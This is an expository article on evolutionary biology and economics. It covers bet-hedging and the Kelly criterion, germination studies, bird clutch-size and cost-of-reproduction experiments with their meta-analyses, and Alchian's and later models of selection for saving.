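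The evidence on body size is mixed. On seven islands where researchers changed the number of brown anoles, a small lizard, crowding favoured larger bodies, as Pianka's list predicts. Among the wild Soay sheep of Scotland, high density favours smaller bodies and shorter generations than low density does, contrary to the list.

It is still unclear how common density-dependent selection is. Animals often do worse when crowded, but crowding changes which type does best only if it harms some types more than others. *Evolution in Population Parameters* (2013) found much less evidence for that change than for the overall harm, even in the least killifish, a small fish whose life history varies with density in the way the theory predicts. Ten years later, Travis and colleagues concluded that density-dependent selection is not rare, but that few studies have measured enough about a population to predict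 the effects of this selection.

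## Uncertain environments and bet-hedging, 1966 to the present

The storms in the last example killed the same proportion of fast and slow animals. But bad years often harm some types more than others, and then the type with the best average growth can lose to another, even without crowding.

The reason is that growth multiplies from year to year. A type that doubles one year and halves the next is back where it started, although its growth factors of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. Its long-run growth is the geometric mean of its yearly growth factors, the single number that would give the same total growth if it applied every year:

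(λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₜ)^(1/t)

Suppose good and bad years are equally common. A risky type multiplies by 3 in good years and by 0.5 in bad ones, while a steady type multiplies by 1.4 every year. The risky type has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.75, but its geometric mean is lower, at √(3 × 0.5) ≈ 1.22. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the risky type has multiplied by about 58 and the steady type by about 837. A type whose growth factor is zero in any year goes extinct, however good its other years were.

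Lewontin and Cohen's *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (1969) showed that a population's expected size can be misleading, because it may grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one. For example, if a population of one million has an equal chance each year of doubling or shrinking to 40% of its size, its expected size after 100 years is about 83 trillion. But if 50 of those years are good and 50 are bad, only about 14 individuals are left. Overall, the population has about a 10% chance of ending up larger than it started. The average is so high because of a few very rare histories with far more good years than bad.

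### Cohen's seed bank

In many annual desert plants, some seeds stay dormant in the soil even in years when others from the same plant germinate. Dan Cohen explained this in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). In his model, a seed can either germinate and leave a number of new seeds that depends on the weather, or stay in the soil, where it may die.

Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, that a germinating seed leaves nine seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and that every dormant seed survives. If a share g of the seeds germinates each year, the growth factor is 9g + (1 − g) in a good year and 1 − g in a bad one.

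| Share germinating | Growth factor, good year | Growth factor, bad year | Ordinary average | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 43.75% | 4.50 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 1.59 |
| 60% | 5.80 | 0.40 | 3.10 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 7.40 | 0.20 | 3.80 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 8.20 | 0.10 | 4.15 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 0 | 4.50 | 0 |

The type that germinates all its seeds has the highest average yearly growth factor, 4.5, but it dies out in the first bad year, so its chance of lasting ten years is one in 1,024. The type that germinates about 44% has the highest long-run growth, and its numbers increase about 104-fold over five good and five bad years. Rees (1994) points out that a type that never germinated would also die out, because real seeds do not survive in the soil forever.

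Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average yield in exchange for less variation between good and bad periods. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* applies the term only if the strategy lowers the arithmetic mean and raises the geometric mean. It distinguishes diversifying bet-hedging, in which members of a type do different things, from conservative bet-hedging, in which they all take the safer option. Cohen's seeds diversify, while a bird that always lays a smaller clutch is conservative.

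If good years have probability p and a germinating seed leaves Y seeds in a good year, the best share of seeds to germinate is (pY − 1)/(Y − 1), as long as pY is more than one. When Y is large, this is close to p, a result that Rees credits to Cohen. Deaths among dormant seeds have little effect on the best share. If half the dormant seeds died each year, the best share in the example would rise only from 44% to 47%, although long-run growth would fall to 1.09.

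The severity of bad years matters much more. If a germinating seed left an average of half a seed in a bad year, instead of none, the best share to germinate would be 94%. If it left 0.53 or more, the best share would be 100%, even though a dormant seed would still do nearly twice as well that year. Variation between years therefore favours a seed bank only if the bad years are close to total failures.

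### Kelly's rule for sizing bets

Ten years before Cohen published his seed-bank model, John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out the same mathematics for gambling. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable private wire and can bet on them at even odds. If 60% of the tips are right, betting everything each time gives the highest expected capital, which grows by 20% per bet. But the gambler loses everything at the first wrong tip, so he would be "broke with probability one" if he kept playing.

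If he bets a fraction f of his capital each time, the logarithm of his capital grows on average by

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Betting a fifth of his capital each time increases it by about 2% per bet in the long run.

In the seed example, a germinating seed is like a dollar bet that pays back nine dollars half of the time, and a dormant seed is like a dollar kept. Kelly's formula for this bet gives 43.75%, which is also the best share of seeds to germinate. *Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) describes bet-hedging as an optimal strategy of the Kelly type.

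Kelly used logarithms because they turn repeated multiplication into addition, so that luck averages out over many bets. He did not assume that the gambler disliked risk or valued each extra dollar less than the last. A gambler who bets the best fraction of his money will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone using a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. Kelly contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. The geometric mean matters only when the result of one round becomes the stake for the next, as it does for seeds.

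Most gamblers who use Kelly's rule bet less than the full fraction to reduce their risk, according to *Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022), but a type of plant that did the equivalent would lose ground to one that germinated the full share of its seeds. A single seed can't divide itself, so a plant can hedge only across many seeds. Bacteria do something similar when each cell switches at random between a growing state and one that resists threats such as antibiotics. No cell hedges by itself, but *Playing it safe* (2023) explains that the population grows fastest when the proportions of cells in each state match Kelly's bet.

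In Kelly's simplest case, only one bet can win, and the gambler should divide his money in proportion to each outcome's probability. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) notes that this rule can fail in biology, where several forms may grow in the same environment. In the seed example, dormant seeds keep their value in both good and bad years, so the best share is 44% rather than 50%.

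Both theories also assume an unlimited number of rounds, as *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) points out. A real population is finite and may die out before good and bad luck average out. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites a study of two types whose geometric means differed by about 0.01. The type more likely to take over switched at a population size of around 100. The geometric mean is therefore a good guide for large populations over long periods, but a weaker one for a few dozen plants.

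### Shared and independent risk

The seed example assumes that a bad year ruins every seedling at once. Suppose instead that each seedling has its own 50% chance of failure, perhaps because some seeds land on good soil and others on bad. If 1,000 seeds germinate, they leave about 4,500 seeds, and the total rarely differs from that by more than 300. The growth factor is close to 4.5 every year, so a type that kept seeds dormant would fall behind.

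A very small lineage can still die out when its seeds face independent risks. A single seed has a 50% chance of leaving no offspring, but a lineage that starts with ten seeds has only about one chance in a thousand of ever dying out. If the seeds share the same risk, germinating all of them makes extinction certain.

Many real risks fall between these extremes. The next table is for a hypothetical lineage whose seeds scatter evenly each year over several valleys, each with its own good and bad years.

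| Valleys with independent weather | Best share to germinate | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 1.59 |
| 2 | 69% | 2.20 |
| 5 | 96% | 3.55 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.21 |
| Very many | 100% | 4.50 |

With ten valleys, all of them fail together only once in 1,024 years on average, so a tiny reserve is enough. Scattering seeds provides most of the protection against bad years that dormancy provided in one valley, with little loss of average yield.

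The same distinction applies to birds. If predators rob half of the nests in a wood each year, each pair faces a serious risk, but a type with many pairs loses about half of its nests every year and has little variation to hedge against. A cold spring that starves chicks in every nest, however, is a shared risk. Predators can still favour smaller broods for Skutch's reason, if large broods are easier to find, but only because more young then survive on average, which is not hedging.

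### Seeds in the Sonoran Desert and the Sierra Nevada

Winter annuals near Tucson, Arizona, provide the best field evidence. Researchers have followed marked seedlings there since 1982 and counted the seeds left in the soil since 1990. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, used these records to study 12 species. The average share of seeds germinating each year ranged from 9% in *Evax multicaulis*, a small plant in the daisy family, to 69% in *Erodium texanum*, a relative of geraniums.

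The researchers then simulated mutants that germinated different shares of their seeds over 1,500 years, drawing each year's conditions from the real records, to find the share that no mutant could beat. This share was below 100% for every species, and species with higher predicted shares generally had higher observed ones (a correlation of 0.65). The real plants often germinated a smaller share of their seeds than the model predicted. Gremer and colleagues suggest that 30 years of records may not include the worst conditions these species have evolved under.

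*Non-genetic variability* (2020) reports that desert annual species whose success varies more from year to year germinate a smaller share of their seeds, which Cohen's model also predicts.

Seeds can also respond to signs of a good season, such as heavy rain. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist*, Cohen extended his model to organisms with partial information, like Kelly's gambler with his wire. If a sign in the seed example were right 80% of the time, the plant should germinate about 78% of its seeds after a promising sign and 10% after a poor one, which would raise its long-run growth from 1.59 to 1.93. The Sonoran plants appear both to hedge and to respond to signs. In all 12 species, more seeds tended to germinate in years when seedlings did well, but a hypothetical type with perfect foresight would have done better.

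Evidence from a Californian wildflower is much less favourable to bet-hedging. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues followed 20 populations of *Clarkia xantiana* in the southern Sierra Nevada for 15 years (*Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns*, 2023). They buried bags of seeds to measure germination and survival underground, and compared each population's growth with and without its seed bank.

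| Test | Populations that passed |
|---|---|
| Seed bank lowers average growth | 20 of 20 |
| Seed bank reduces variation in growth | 20 of 20 |
| Seed bank raises long-run growth | 7 of 20 |

In most populations, then, the seed bank lowered the average without the long-run gain needed for a successful hedge. All seven exceptions had at least one year when reproduction failed or no seedlings survived in the permanent plots, which agrees with the earlier calculation that only near-total failures favour a seed bank. However, in every population fewer than 30% of seeds germinated, and the best germination fraction was often two to five times the observed one.

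Siegmund and colleagues acknowledge that fifteen years may have been too short to include a failure in some populations. But rare failures would justify only a small reserve of seeds, so something else must be keeping so many *Clarkia* seeds in the ground. If reproduction failed completely one year in 50 and each germinating seed left nine seeds in the other years, it would be best for 98% of seeds to germinate.

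### Clutches and repeated breeding

In 1987 Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins applied the same reasoning to the great tits of Wytham Woods. Lack's hypothesis had considered only the average number of surviving young, but the typical clutch was smaller than the one that maximized that average. Boyce and Perrins found that birds with large clutches did especially badly in bad years, and argued that this could explain the difference.

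Suppose, using invented figures, that one year in four is bad. A type with large clutches has a growth factor of 1.20 in good years and 0.55 in bad ones, and a type with smaller clutches has 1.12 and 0.75. The large-clutch type has the higher ordinary average, 1.04 compared with 1.03, but in the long run it shrinks by about 1.3% a year while the other grows by about 1.3%.

This explanation competes with individual optimization because it requires that larger clutches would produce more young on average, whereas Pettifor found no significant gain in recruits from enlarged broods. The birds also vary their clutch size with the season, which would reduce the need to hedge with a fixed clutch size. The average at Wytham has ranged from 7.7 to 12.1 eggs between years.

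Parents that survive a bad year limit the damage as dormant seeds do, which adds to Charnov and Schaffer's reason for breeding repeatedly. Suppose all young die in half of the years. An annual with no seed bank then dies out however many seeds it sets in the good years. A perennial with 80% adult survival and two surviving offspring in each good year multiplies by 2.8 in good years and 0.8 in bad ones, or about 1.50 a year over the long run. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* lists repeated breeding as a possible form of bet-hedging, along with variation in offspring size and in how long animals stay dormant.

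### Traits that only look like hedges

The main difficulty is that all of these traits could have evolved for other reasons. A parent may breed repeatedly because adults survive better than newborns, even if every year is the same. A small clutch may protect the parent's health or leave each chick better fed.

Variation in germination time among seeds may not be an adaptation. Simons (2014) notes that seeds from the same plant can germinate at different times simply because local conditions affect them differently. This variation would look like diversifying bet-hedging even if selection had never favoured it.

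Crowding can also favour dormancy, even when the weather is constant. When most seeds germinate together, the seedlings compete, and a seed that waits may grow up with fewer neighbours. Gremer and colleagues included this competition in their model, but Siegmund and colleagues did not, so competition may account for some of the unexplained dormancy in *Clarkia*.

One form of bet-hedging can also reduce the need for another. In the model in *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments*, seeds that germinate early in the season do best on average, but a type whose seeds all germinate early dies out when the growing season starts late. Keeping some seeds dormant until another year prevents this and lets the plant risk more of its remaining seeds on an early start. Someone who studied only the timing within a season might conclude that the plant was taking too much risk.

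A convincing test therefore has to measure survival and reproduction over many years, including bad ones, and compare long-run growth with and without the trait. Gremer and colleagues consider rigorous tests rare. They are even harder to do in long-lived animals, because an animal's breeding life may include only a few very bad years.

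## Testing the cost of reproduction, 1980s to 2026

Williams's argument for restraint depends on the cost of reproduction, the idea that a parent that works harder for its young now should survive or breed less well later. The simplest test compares wild parents that raise many young with those that raise few. But the parents with more young often survive better, so raising a large family can appear to benefit them.

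Birds that lay clutches of different sizes also tend to differ in age, laying date and territory quality, all of which can affect their survival.

### Rich and poor parents

In 1986 Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained how such differences can hide a real cost. They separated acquisition, how much of a resource an animal obtains, from allocation, how it divides what it has. Williams's cost is about allocation, but animals also differ in acquisition.

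Suppose each chick takes one unit of food, and each unit a parent keeps raises its chance of surviving the year by 10 percentage points. Poor parents find 8 units and rich parents find 12, and both give half to their chicks.

| Parent | Food found | Chicks | Chance of surviving | Chance of surviving with one extra chick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 8 | 4 | 40% | 30% |
| Rich | 12 | 6 | 60% | 50% |

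Adding a chick to each nest would lower the parents' survival by 10 points, even though survival in natural broods would be 10 points higher for each extra chick. Both measurements are correct, but only the experiment measures what a given parent loses by raising another chick.

If every parent found 10 units of food but divided it differently, researchers could see the trade-off without an experiment. Parents with four chicks would keep six units and have a 60% chance of surviving, while parents with six chicks would keep four units and have a 40% chance.

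In real populations both acquisition and allocation vary, and the pattern depends on which varies more. Let C be the food a parent gives to its chicks and U the food it keeps. Let T be the total, C + U, and D the difference, C − U. Then C = (T + D)/2 and U = (T − D)/2, which gives

Cov(C, U) = ¼ [Var(T) − Var(D)]

The left side is the covariance, which is positive when parents that give more also keep more. This happens whenever totals vary more between parents than differences do. Similarly, people with expensive houses often have expensive cars, although any one household that spends more on its house has less left for a car.

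A positive correlation between brood size and survival is therefore compatible with a large cost of reproduction, a small one or none. To measure the cost, researchers have to change the number of young without changing the resources available to the parents, as brood manipulations do.

### Kestrels and collared flycatchers

Cor Dijkstra, Serge Daan and their colleagues ran one of the clearest experiments, using kestrels in the Netherlands. They published their first results in 1990, and *Parental energy and fitness costs in birds* (Deerenberg, 1996) reports a larger data set from 200 pairs that bred between 1985 and 1990. The researchers matched nests by laying date and clutch size. When the chicks were about a week old, they moved two from one nest to the other.

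| | Two chicks removed | Control | Two chicks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number fledged | 2.95 | 4.61 | 6.35 |
| Parent's energy use (kilojoules per day) | 368 | 428 | 449 |
| Parents seen alive in the study area at least a year later | 61% | 50% | 46% |
| Of the parents later found dead, share that had lived at least another year | 78% | 67% | 40% |

The third row alone does not prove that the extra chicks killed any parents, because an exhausted bird may move away and breed elsewhere. The team therefore also used 63 reports from members of the public who had found ringed birds freshly dead. Among parents that had raised two extra chicks, 60% had died before the end of the first winter, compared with 29% of the others. The birds in the three groups had died at similar distances from the study area, so differences in dispersal don't seem to explain the result.

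The extra deaths came between November and March, months after the young had left the nest, so they are unlikely to be the result of predators catching more parents while they hunted for their broods. Deerenberg suggests that hard work may weaken the immune system, and that this becomes fatal only when the weather worsens and food runs short. Parents with extra chicks used only 22% more energy per day than parents with reduced broods, but were nearly three times as likely to die within the year.

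However, only 15 of the dead birds had raised enlarged broods, and the two measures of survival lead to very different conclusions about fitness. Pairs with enlarged broods fledged an average of 1.74 more young than control pairs. Based on the birds found dead, raising an enlarged brood reduced the number of surviving parents by an average of 0.53 per pair, so each extra fledgling would need a 31% chance of surviving to breed to make up for the loss. Based on the birds seen alive, a 4% chance would be enough.

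In 1988, Lars Gustafsson and William Sutherland reported a different kind of cost in collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland. They too added chicks to some nests and took them from others. Parents with enlarged broods survived about as well as the rest, but they laid smaller clutches in later years.

A loss like this can matter as much as an early death. Suppose the population is steady and raising one extra chick this year means raising half a chick fewer in every later year. A parent with a 50% chance of surviving each year has one more breeding season on average, so it loses half a chick. A parent with an 80% chance has four more on average, so it loses two chicks. A study that recorded only the parents' survival would miss the loss in both cases.

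Clear effects on survival were uncommon in these early experiments. Apart from the kestrels, Deerenberg lists them only in pied flycatchers and blue tits, and another researcher disputed the blue tit result. In several other experiments, parents that raised an enlarged first brood were less likely to attempt a second brood that summer.

### Pooling the experiments

When results are this mixed, it helps to estimate an average effect across many experiments. Eduardo Santos and Shinichi Nakagawa did this in 2012 with 29 studies of 19 bird species. McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, report that the analysis found about 25% lower survival in males with enlarged broods than in control males, but no effect in females, and that reducing the brood had little effect on either sex. This was weak support for a cost that is expected to be nearly universal.

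Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined experiments with studies of natural broods to test van Noordwijk and de Jong's explanation directly. They collected 58 estimates from brood manipulations and 20 from natural variation in clutch size, covering 30 species in 46 papers. Each estimate measures how a parent's odds of surviving to the next year (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying) change with the number of young it raises. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the odds, so a negative number means that more young are associated with lower survival.

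| Increase in clutch size | Experiments | Natural variation |
|---|---|---|
| One more egg or chick | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| One standard deviation for the species | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| One more average clutch for the species | −0.27 | +0.39 |

In every row, the two columns have opposite signs, and the difference between them is statistically significant. Van Noordwijk and de Jong's explanation predicts this pattern, and Winder and colleagues present it as the first evidence for that explanation from a meta-analysis.

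Of the individual estimates, only the two in the last row differ significantly from zero. That row accounts for an extra chick being more work in some species than in others. If a bird that normally raises two chicks has a 50% chance of surviving, the estimate of −0.27 implies that raising a third lowers that chance to about 47%. In a species that normally raises eleven, one more chick lowers it by less than one percentage point. Males and females did not differ, unlike in the 2012 analysis.

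Despite their paper's title, Winder and colleagues did find a survival cost, and McKinnon and colleagues cite the paper as strong support for the idea that extra young reduce parents' survival. Winder and colleagues dispute only whether the cost is large enough to explain why birds don't lay more eggs.

They used projections to argue that it is not. They imagined populations of 100 birds with average clutches of two to ten eggs and annual survival of 20% to 70%. In each case they compared the lifetime output of birds raising normal broods and birds raising one to five extra chicks every year. With the average measured cost of −0.05 per chick, the birds with extra chicks had higher lifetime output, especially in short-lived species with small clutches. The advantage was slight for combinations of clutch size and survival that occur in real birds.

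Winder and colleagues conclude that, within a species' normal range, clutch size has little effect on fitness through parental survival. Costs become serious only when a brood exceeds that range. They argue that this explains why clutch size varies so much within a species, while the fast–slow continuum between species is so clear. Some birds also have traits that improve both breeding and survival, and these differences in quality further obscure any cost.

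The evidence is less precise than this conclusion suggests. The average effect of −0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to +0.04. When Winder and colleagues used a cost of −0.15, just below that interval, fitness fell in almost all cases.

In the invented example in the section on Lack, a brood of five was best if each chick lowered the parent's chance of survival by at least 0.024, and six was best if the reduction was smaller. For that parent, an effect of −0.05 is a reduction of about 0.012, which favours six. An effect of −0.14 is a reduction of about 0.033, which favours five. The available experiments therefore don't establish whether the cost is large enough to change the best brood size.

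Winder and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the positive figures for natural variation. Birds that are ill or close to death may lay fewer eggs in their last year, so small clutches would be associated with low survival even if no bird had been of better quality to begin with. The two sets of studies also cover partly different birds. Of the 28 species in the experiments, Winder and colleagues found studies of natural variation for ten, and for close relatives of another six.

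### What the referees said

The journal *eLife* published the referees' reports alongside an earlier version of Winder's *The optimal clutch size revisited*. The editors originally judged both the meta-analysis and the theoretical model inadequate. After several revisions, the journal rated the evidence "solid".

One referee argued that enlarging a brood may harm the chicks more than the parents. If parents do not work much harder to feed a larger brood, they will survive well, but each chick will get less food and be less likely to live to breed. The projections assumed that an extra chick was as likely to breed as any other.

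In *Effect of brood size manipulations on parents and offspring*, a study of barn owls, Roulin, Ducrest and Dijkstra (1999) describe how parents with a hungrier brood can either work harder and risk their own future breeding, or carry on as before and let some chicks die. The theory suggests that parents in long-lived species should limit any extra effort.

Winder and colleagues replied that critics can always propose another trade-off that nobody has measured. They had set out to test the one biologists invoke most often. In many experiments, enlarged broods do gain more weight in total, so those parents were not already at their limit. This is a reasonable defence of the survival estimate, but it doesn't justify using that estimate alone to work out how fitness changes with clutch size.

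The same referee raised two further problems with the experiments. Adding a hatched chick spares the mother the work of producing an egg, a weakness that also affected the earlier tests of Lack's hypothesis. Also, most experiments last one season. In jackdaws, extra chicks reduced parents' survival only when researchers enlarged the broods of the same birds year after year. Winder and colleagues point out that the jackdaw study had no group with broods enlarged in just one year, so it can't show whether the damage builds up faster than the extra work does.

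A second referee objected that the paper had no equations linking food, effort and survival, and argued that a model with a strong trade-off could produce exactly the same projections. The referee's example resembled the rich and poor parents above, where variation in quality hides a large cost. But such variation hides a cost only in natural broods. If an experiment assigns extra chicks at random and the parents actually do the extra work, a large cost should cause more of them to die. The first referee therefore raised the more damaging possibility, that many parents don't do the extra work.

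A referee later reviewed Winder and colleagues' paper favourably and considered it part of a slow shift away from the assumption that an animal that does well in one respect must do badly in another. The referee cited similar findings in guppies, killifish and fruit flies, where longer life or slower ageing was also associated with more offspring.

### Do parents work harder?

McKinnon and colleagues' own meta-analysis covers the missing step by estimating how much parents change their behaviour when researchers alter their brood. It combines 313 estimates from 62 studies of 31 bird species. Most of the estimates are of how often parents brought food to the nest.

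Parents responded in the direction the theory predicts. Those with extra chicks increased their care by 0.36 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.54), and those with fewer chicks reduced it by 0.47 (0.28 to 0.66). For a change of the same relative size, parents responded about twice as strongly to losing chicks as to gaining them. Similarly, the kestrels' energy use fell by 14% when they lost two chicks and rose by only 5% when they gained two.

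The theory can explain this asymmetry if the harm from extra work rises steeply enough. Suppose that each of n chicks benefits in proportion to the parent's effort x, and that the parent loses x³/3 in future offspring. The best effort maximizes nx − x³/3, which gives x = √n. With four chicks, the best effort is 2. Adding two chicks raises it to 2.45, a 22% increase, and removing two lowers it to 1.41, a 29% decrease.

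McKinnon and colleagues also suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on this curve. In nature, chicks often disappear from nests, sometimes because a predator has found them, so a parent whose brood has just shrunk may stay away because the place seems dangerous. But the number of chicks never increases naturally, so parents may not have evolved a specific response to added chicks.

The theory also predicts that parents' responses to brood size should differ between species. In a species whose adults live long and breed many times, overwork puts more future breeding at risk, so parents should increase their care less when the brood grows and reduce it more when the brood shrinks. McKinnon and colleagues tested whether life-history traits explained the differences between results.

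| Included in the analysis | Variation in parents' responses explained |
|---|---|
| Whether the brood grew or shrank | 2.0% |
| The same, with the species' clutch size | 2.2% |
| The same, with adult survival | 2.4% |
| The same, with number of broods per year | 3.5% |
| The same, with lifetime productivity | 4.8% |
| Relative size of the change in the brood | 18.1% |

Clutch size and adult survival add almost nothing to the variation explained. Lifetime productivity, which combines clutch size, survival and broods per year, explains slightly more. The percentages explained rise to between about 5% and 14% when one study with unusually large effects is excluded, but most of the variation still has some other cause. Much of it lies between studies, which suggests that local conditions or methods matter a good deal.

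This is a poor result for the theory, although the data were not well suited to testing it. Nearly half of the estimates come from great tits, pied flycatchers and house sparrows. Long-lived birds are also hard to test. Red-tailed tropicbirds, for example, lay a single egg, so researchers can't reduce the brood, and adding one chick doubles it.

How researchers measured care is a bigger problem. In the 27 estimates based on the weight of food delivered, the response was only 0.13 standard deviations and not clearly different from zero. Parents of enlarged broods may make more trips but bring back smaller prey each time, perhaps because they spend less time searching. If so, counting visits exaggerates the increase in effort, and the real increase is probably too small to kill many parents. Only 11 studies in the 2012 meta-analysis measured both the change in care and the change in survival,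 too few to show whether the parents that worked hardest were the ones that died.

McKinnon and colleagues also suspect that many researchers left out nests where a parent died during the experiment, because they wanted to measure feeding or later survival. That would exclude some of the deaths the theory is about, particularly if parents take more risks to feed a larger brood.

Some of the best support for a trade-off comes from experiments that changed the food supply. Shai Markman and two colleagues gave Palestine sunbird parents extra food of a kind that adults eat but do not feed to their young. Females then spent less time feeding themselves and more time feeding their chicks, and males spent more time defending the nest. The chicks of parents on the richest diet gained more weight than control chicks, even though they ate none of the extra food. This shows that the time parents spent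 maintaining themselves limited the care they gave, but it does not show how much an overworked parent loses later.

### How much of the theory is left

The weakest part of the theory is now the idea that a cost to parents' survival generally limits clutch size in birds. Experiments find this cost, but on average it appears smaller than the gain from another fledgling. If it were the only cost, most birds should lay more eggs than they do.

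Something else must therefore cancel the gain. The most likely cause is the one Lack proposed, that chicks from larger broods survive less well, as they did at Wytham. Smaller clutches in later years, as in the collared flycatchers, may account for some of the rest. Winder and colleagues note that a few studies, including one of kestrels and one of great tits, measured several of these costs in the same population. In those studies, the most common brood size was the best only when the researchers added the costs together.

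By themselves, the small changes in fitness that Winder and colleagues project are consistent with the theory. Fitness is nearly flat close to an optimum because the gains and losses from a small change cancel there. In the earlier model of effort with diminishing returns, the best effort was 0.68.

| Effort | Surviving offspring | Parent's chance of surviving | Growth factor | Loss compared with the best |
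|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.68 | 2.09 | 2.1% |
| 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.58 | 2.13 | 0.4% |
| 0.68 | 1.65 | 0.48 | 2.13 | 0 |
| 0.78 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 2.12 | 0.7% |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 6.2% |

Raising effort from 0.68 to 0.78 reduces the parent's chance of surviving by 13 percentage points, a very large cost, but lowers fitness by less than 1%. A flat fitness curve is therefore not evidence that the cost of reproduction is small. The loss of fitness grows roughly with the square of the distance from the optimum, so halving the distance reduces the loss to about a quarter.

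Selection can act on differences of less than 1% over many generations, as the earlier example of broods of five and six showed. But bad weather, good territories and birds arriving from elsewhere can easily obscure such small differences. Individuals of one species can therefore differ widely in effort without much consequence, and the theory should not be expected to predict exactly what each one does.

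The failure to explain why parents respond differently across species is harder to assess. It is evidence against the simple prediction that long-lived birds will always refuse extra work, but weaker evidence against the idea that long-lived species evolve smaller clutches. That idea depends on average effort over many generations, not on how a parent reacts when its brood suddenly changes size.

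The experiments also provide little evidence about organisms that put everything into reproduction. Adding a chick or two usually raises a parent's effort only slightly above normal, and the theory predicts that such a small increase changes fitness little. The results for kestrels, whose broods grew by more than a third, suggest that parents' survival can fall sharply when effort rises further.

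In *Sterilization and contraception increase lifespan across vertebrates*, Garratt and his colleagues report that animals prevented from reproducing live longer in a wide range of species. One referee called the paper "provocative and stunning" but thought it had fundamental problems. Sterilization also changes hormones and behaviour, so an animal may live longer for reasons other than the food and energy it saves by not breeding.

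## Selection for saving in economics, from Alchian in 1950 to AI-run firms

Economists have also used natural selection to explain behaviour, with profits or wealth in place of offspring. The American economist Armen Alchian gave the best-known version of the argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He largely agreed with the common objection to economics that managers don't know enough to maximize profits, but argued that economists could still predict which firms would survive.

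Alchian gives the example of travellers who leave Chicago by roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows this can predict that everyone still travelling after a while will be on that road, although none of them chose it for that reason. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. The average firm will then use less labour, even if every employer truthfully says that higher wages did not change how many people he hired.

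Alchian compared the imitation of successful firms to heredity, and innovation to mutation. Some innovations happen by accident when firms copy others badly. Positive profits take the place of natural selection, but they are a weak test because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, even if it could do better still. Luck can also keep a firm in business for a long time. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins all day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses his lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand.

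Many readers have taken a stronger claim from the article than the one that best fits its text. Alchian wrote that the mark of success is "realized positive profits, not maximum profits", but Econlib, an online economics library, summarizes the article as arguing that the managers of surviving firms came close to maximizing profits, by luck or by design. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), mainstream economists value the article as a defence of the maximization principle, while evolutionary economists claim it as a revival of their own approach.

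Neither reading implies that surviving firms reinvest. Suppose one firm earns 8% a year on its capital and pays it all to its owners, who spend it, while another earns 5% and reinvests everything. Both pass Alchian's test every year. After 50 years the first firm is still its original size, while the second has grown to more than eleven times its original size despite its lower return. Selection for profit becomes selection for saving only if firms must fund their growth from their own profits. If the 8% return attracts new money from outside investors, the first firm can grow without saving.

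### Natural selection and the rate of saving

Two later models predict how much saving natural selection would favour in people. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) modelled a population that reaches the largest size its environment can sustain. They found that selection favours people who follow what economists call the golden rule, saving just enough to give every generation the highest consumption that can last. These people care as much about future generations' consumption as about their own.

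A simple example with invented numbers shows why this is less than maximal saving. Each year, an economy with k units of capital produces 2√k units of output, and a tenth of its capital wears out and needs replacing.

| Capital | Output per year | Needed to replace worn-out capital | Share of output saved | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
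| 225 | 30 | 22.5 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 0 |

The golden rule here is to save half. People who saved everything would have four times as much capital as those who followed the rule, but nothing to eat, so they would leave no descendants. Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving* that harsh environments in Hansson and Stuart's model select for a stronger preference for saving and lead to sparse populations with a lot of capital per person.

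The anthropologist Alan Rogers reached a different answer in 1994. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, he considered a person who gives up some consumption now so that a relative can have more later. A parent shares only half of its genes with a child. If the population is steady, and the child will be as old when it benefits as the parent is now, the sacrifice increases the parent's fitness only if the benefit more than doubles in the meantime. Doubling over a generation of 30 to 35 years requires a return of about 2% a year, so Rogers predicted a long-run real interest rate of about 2%. If the population grows by 1% a year, the required return rises by about one percentage point, because later births count for less. He also predicted that young adults would discount the future more steeply than older adults.

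A parent that copied itself exactly would share all its genes with its offspring. In a steady population, Rogers's formula would then give no discounting between generations, as in Hansson and Stuart's model. Rogers lists sexual reproduction among the differences between the two models.

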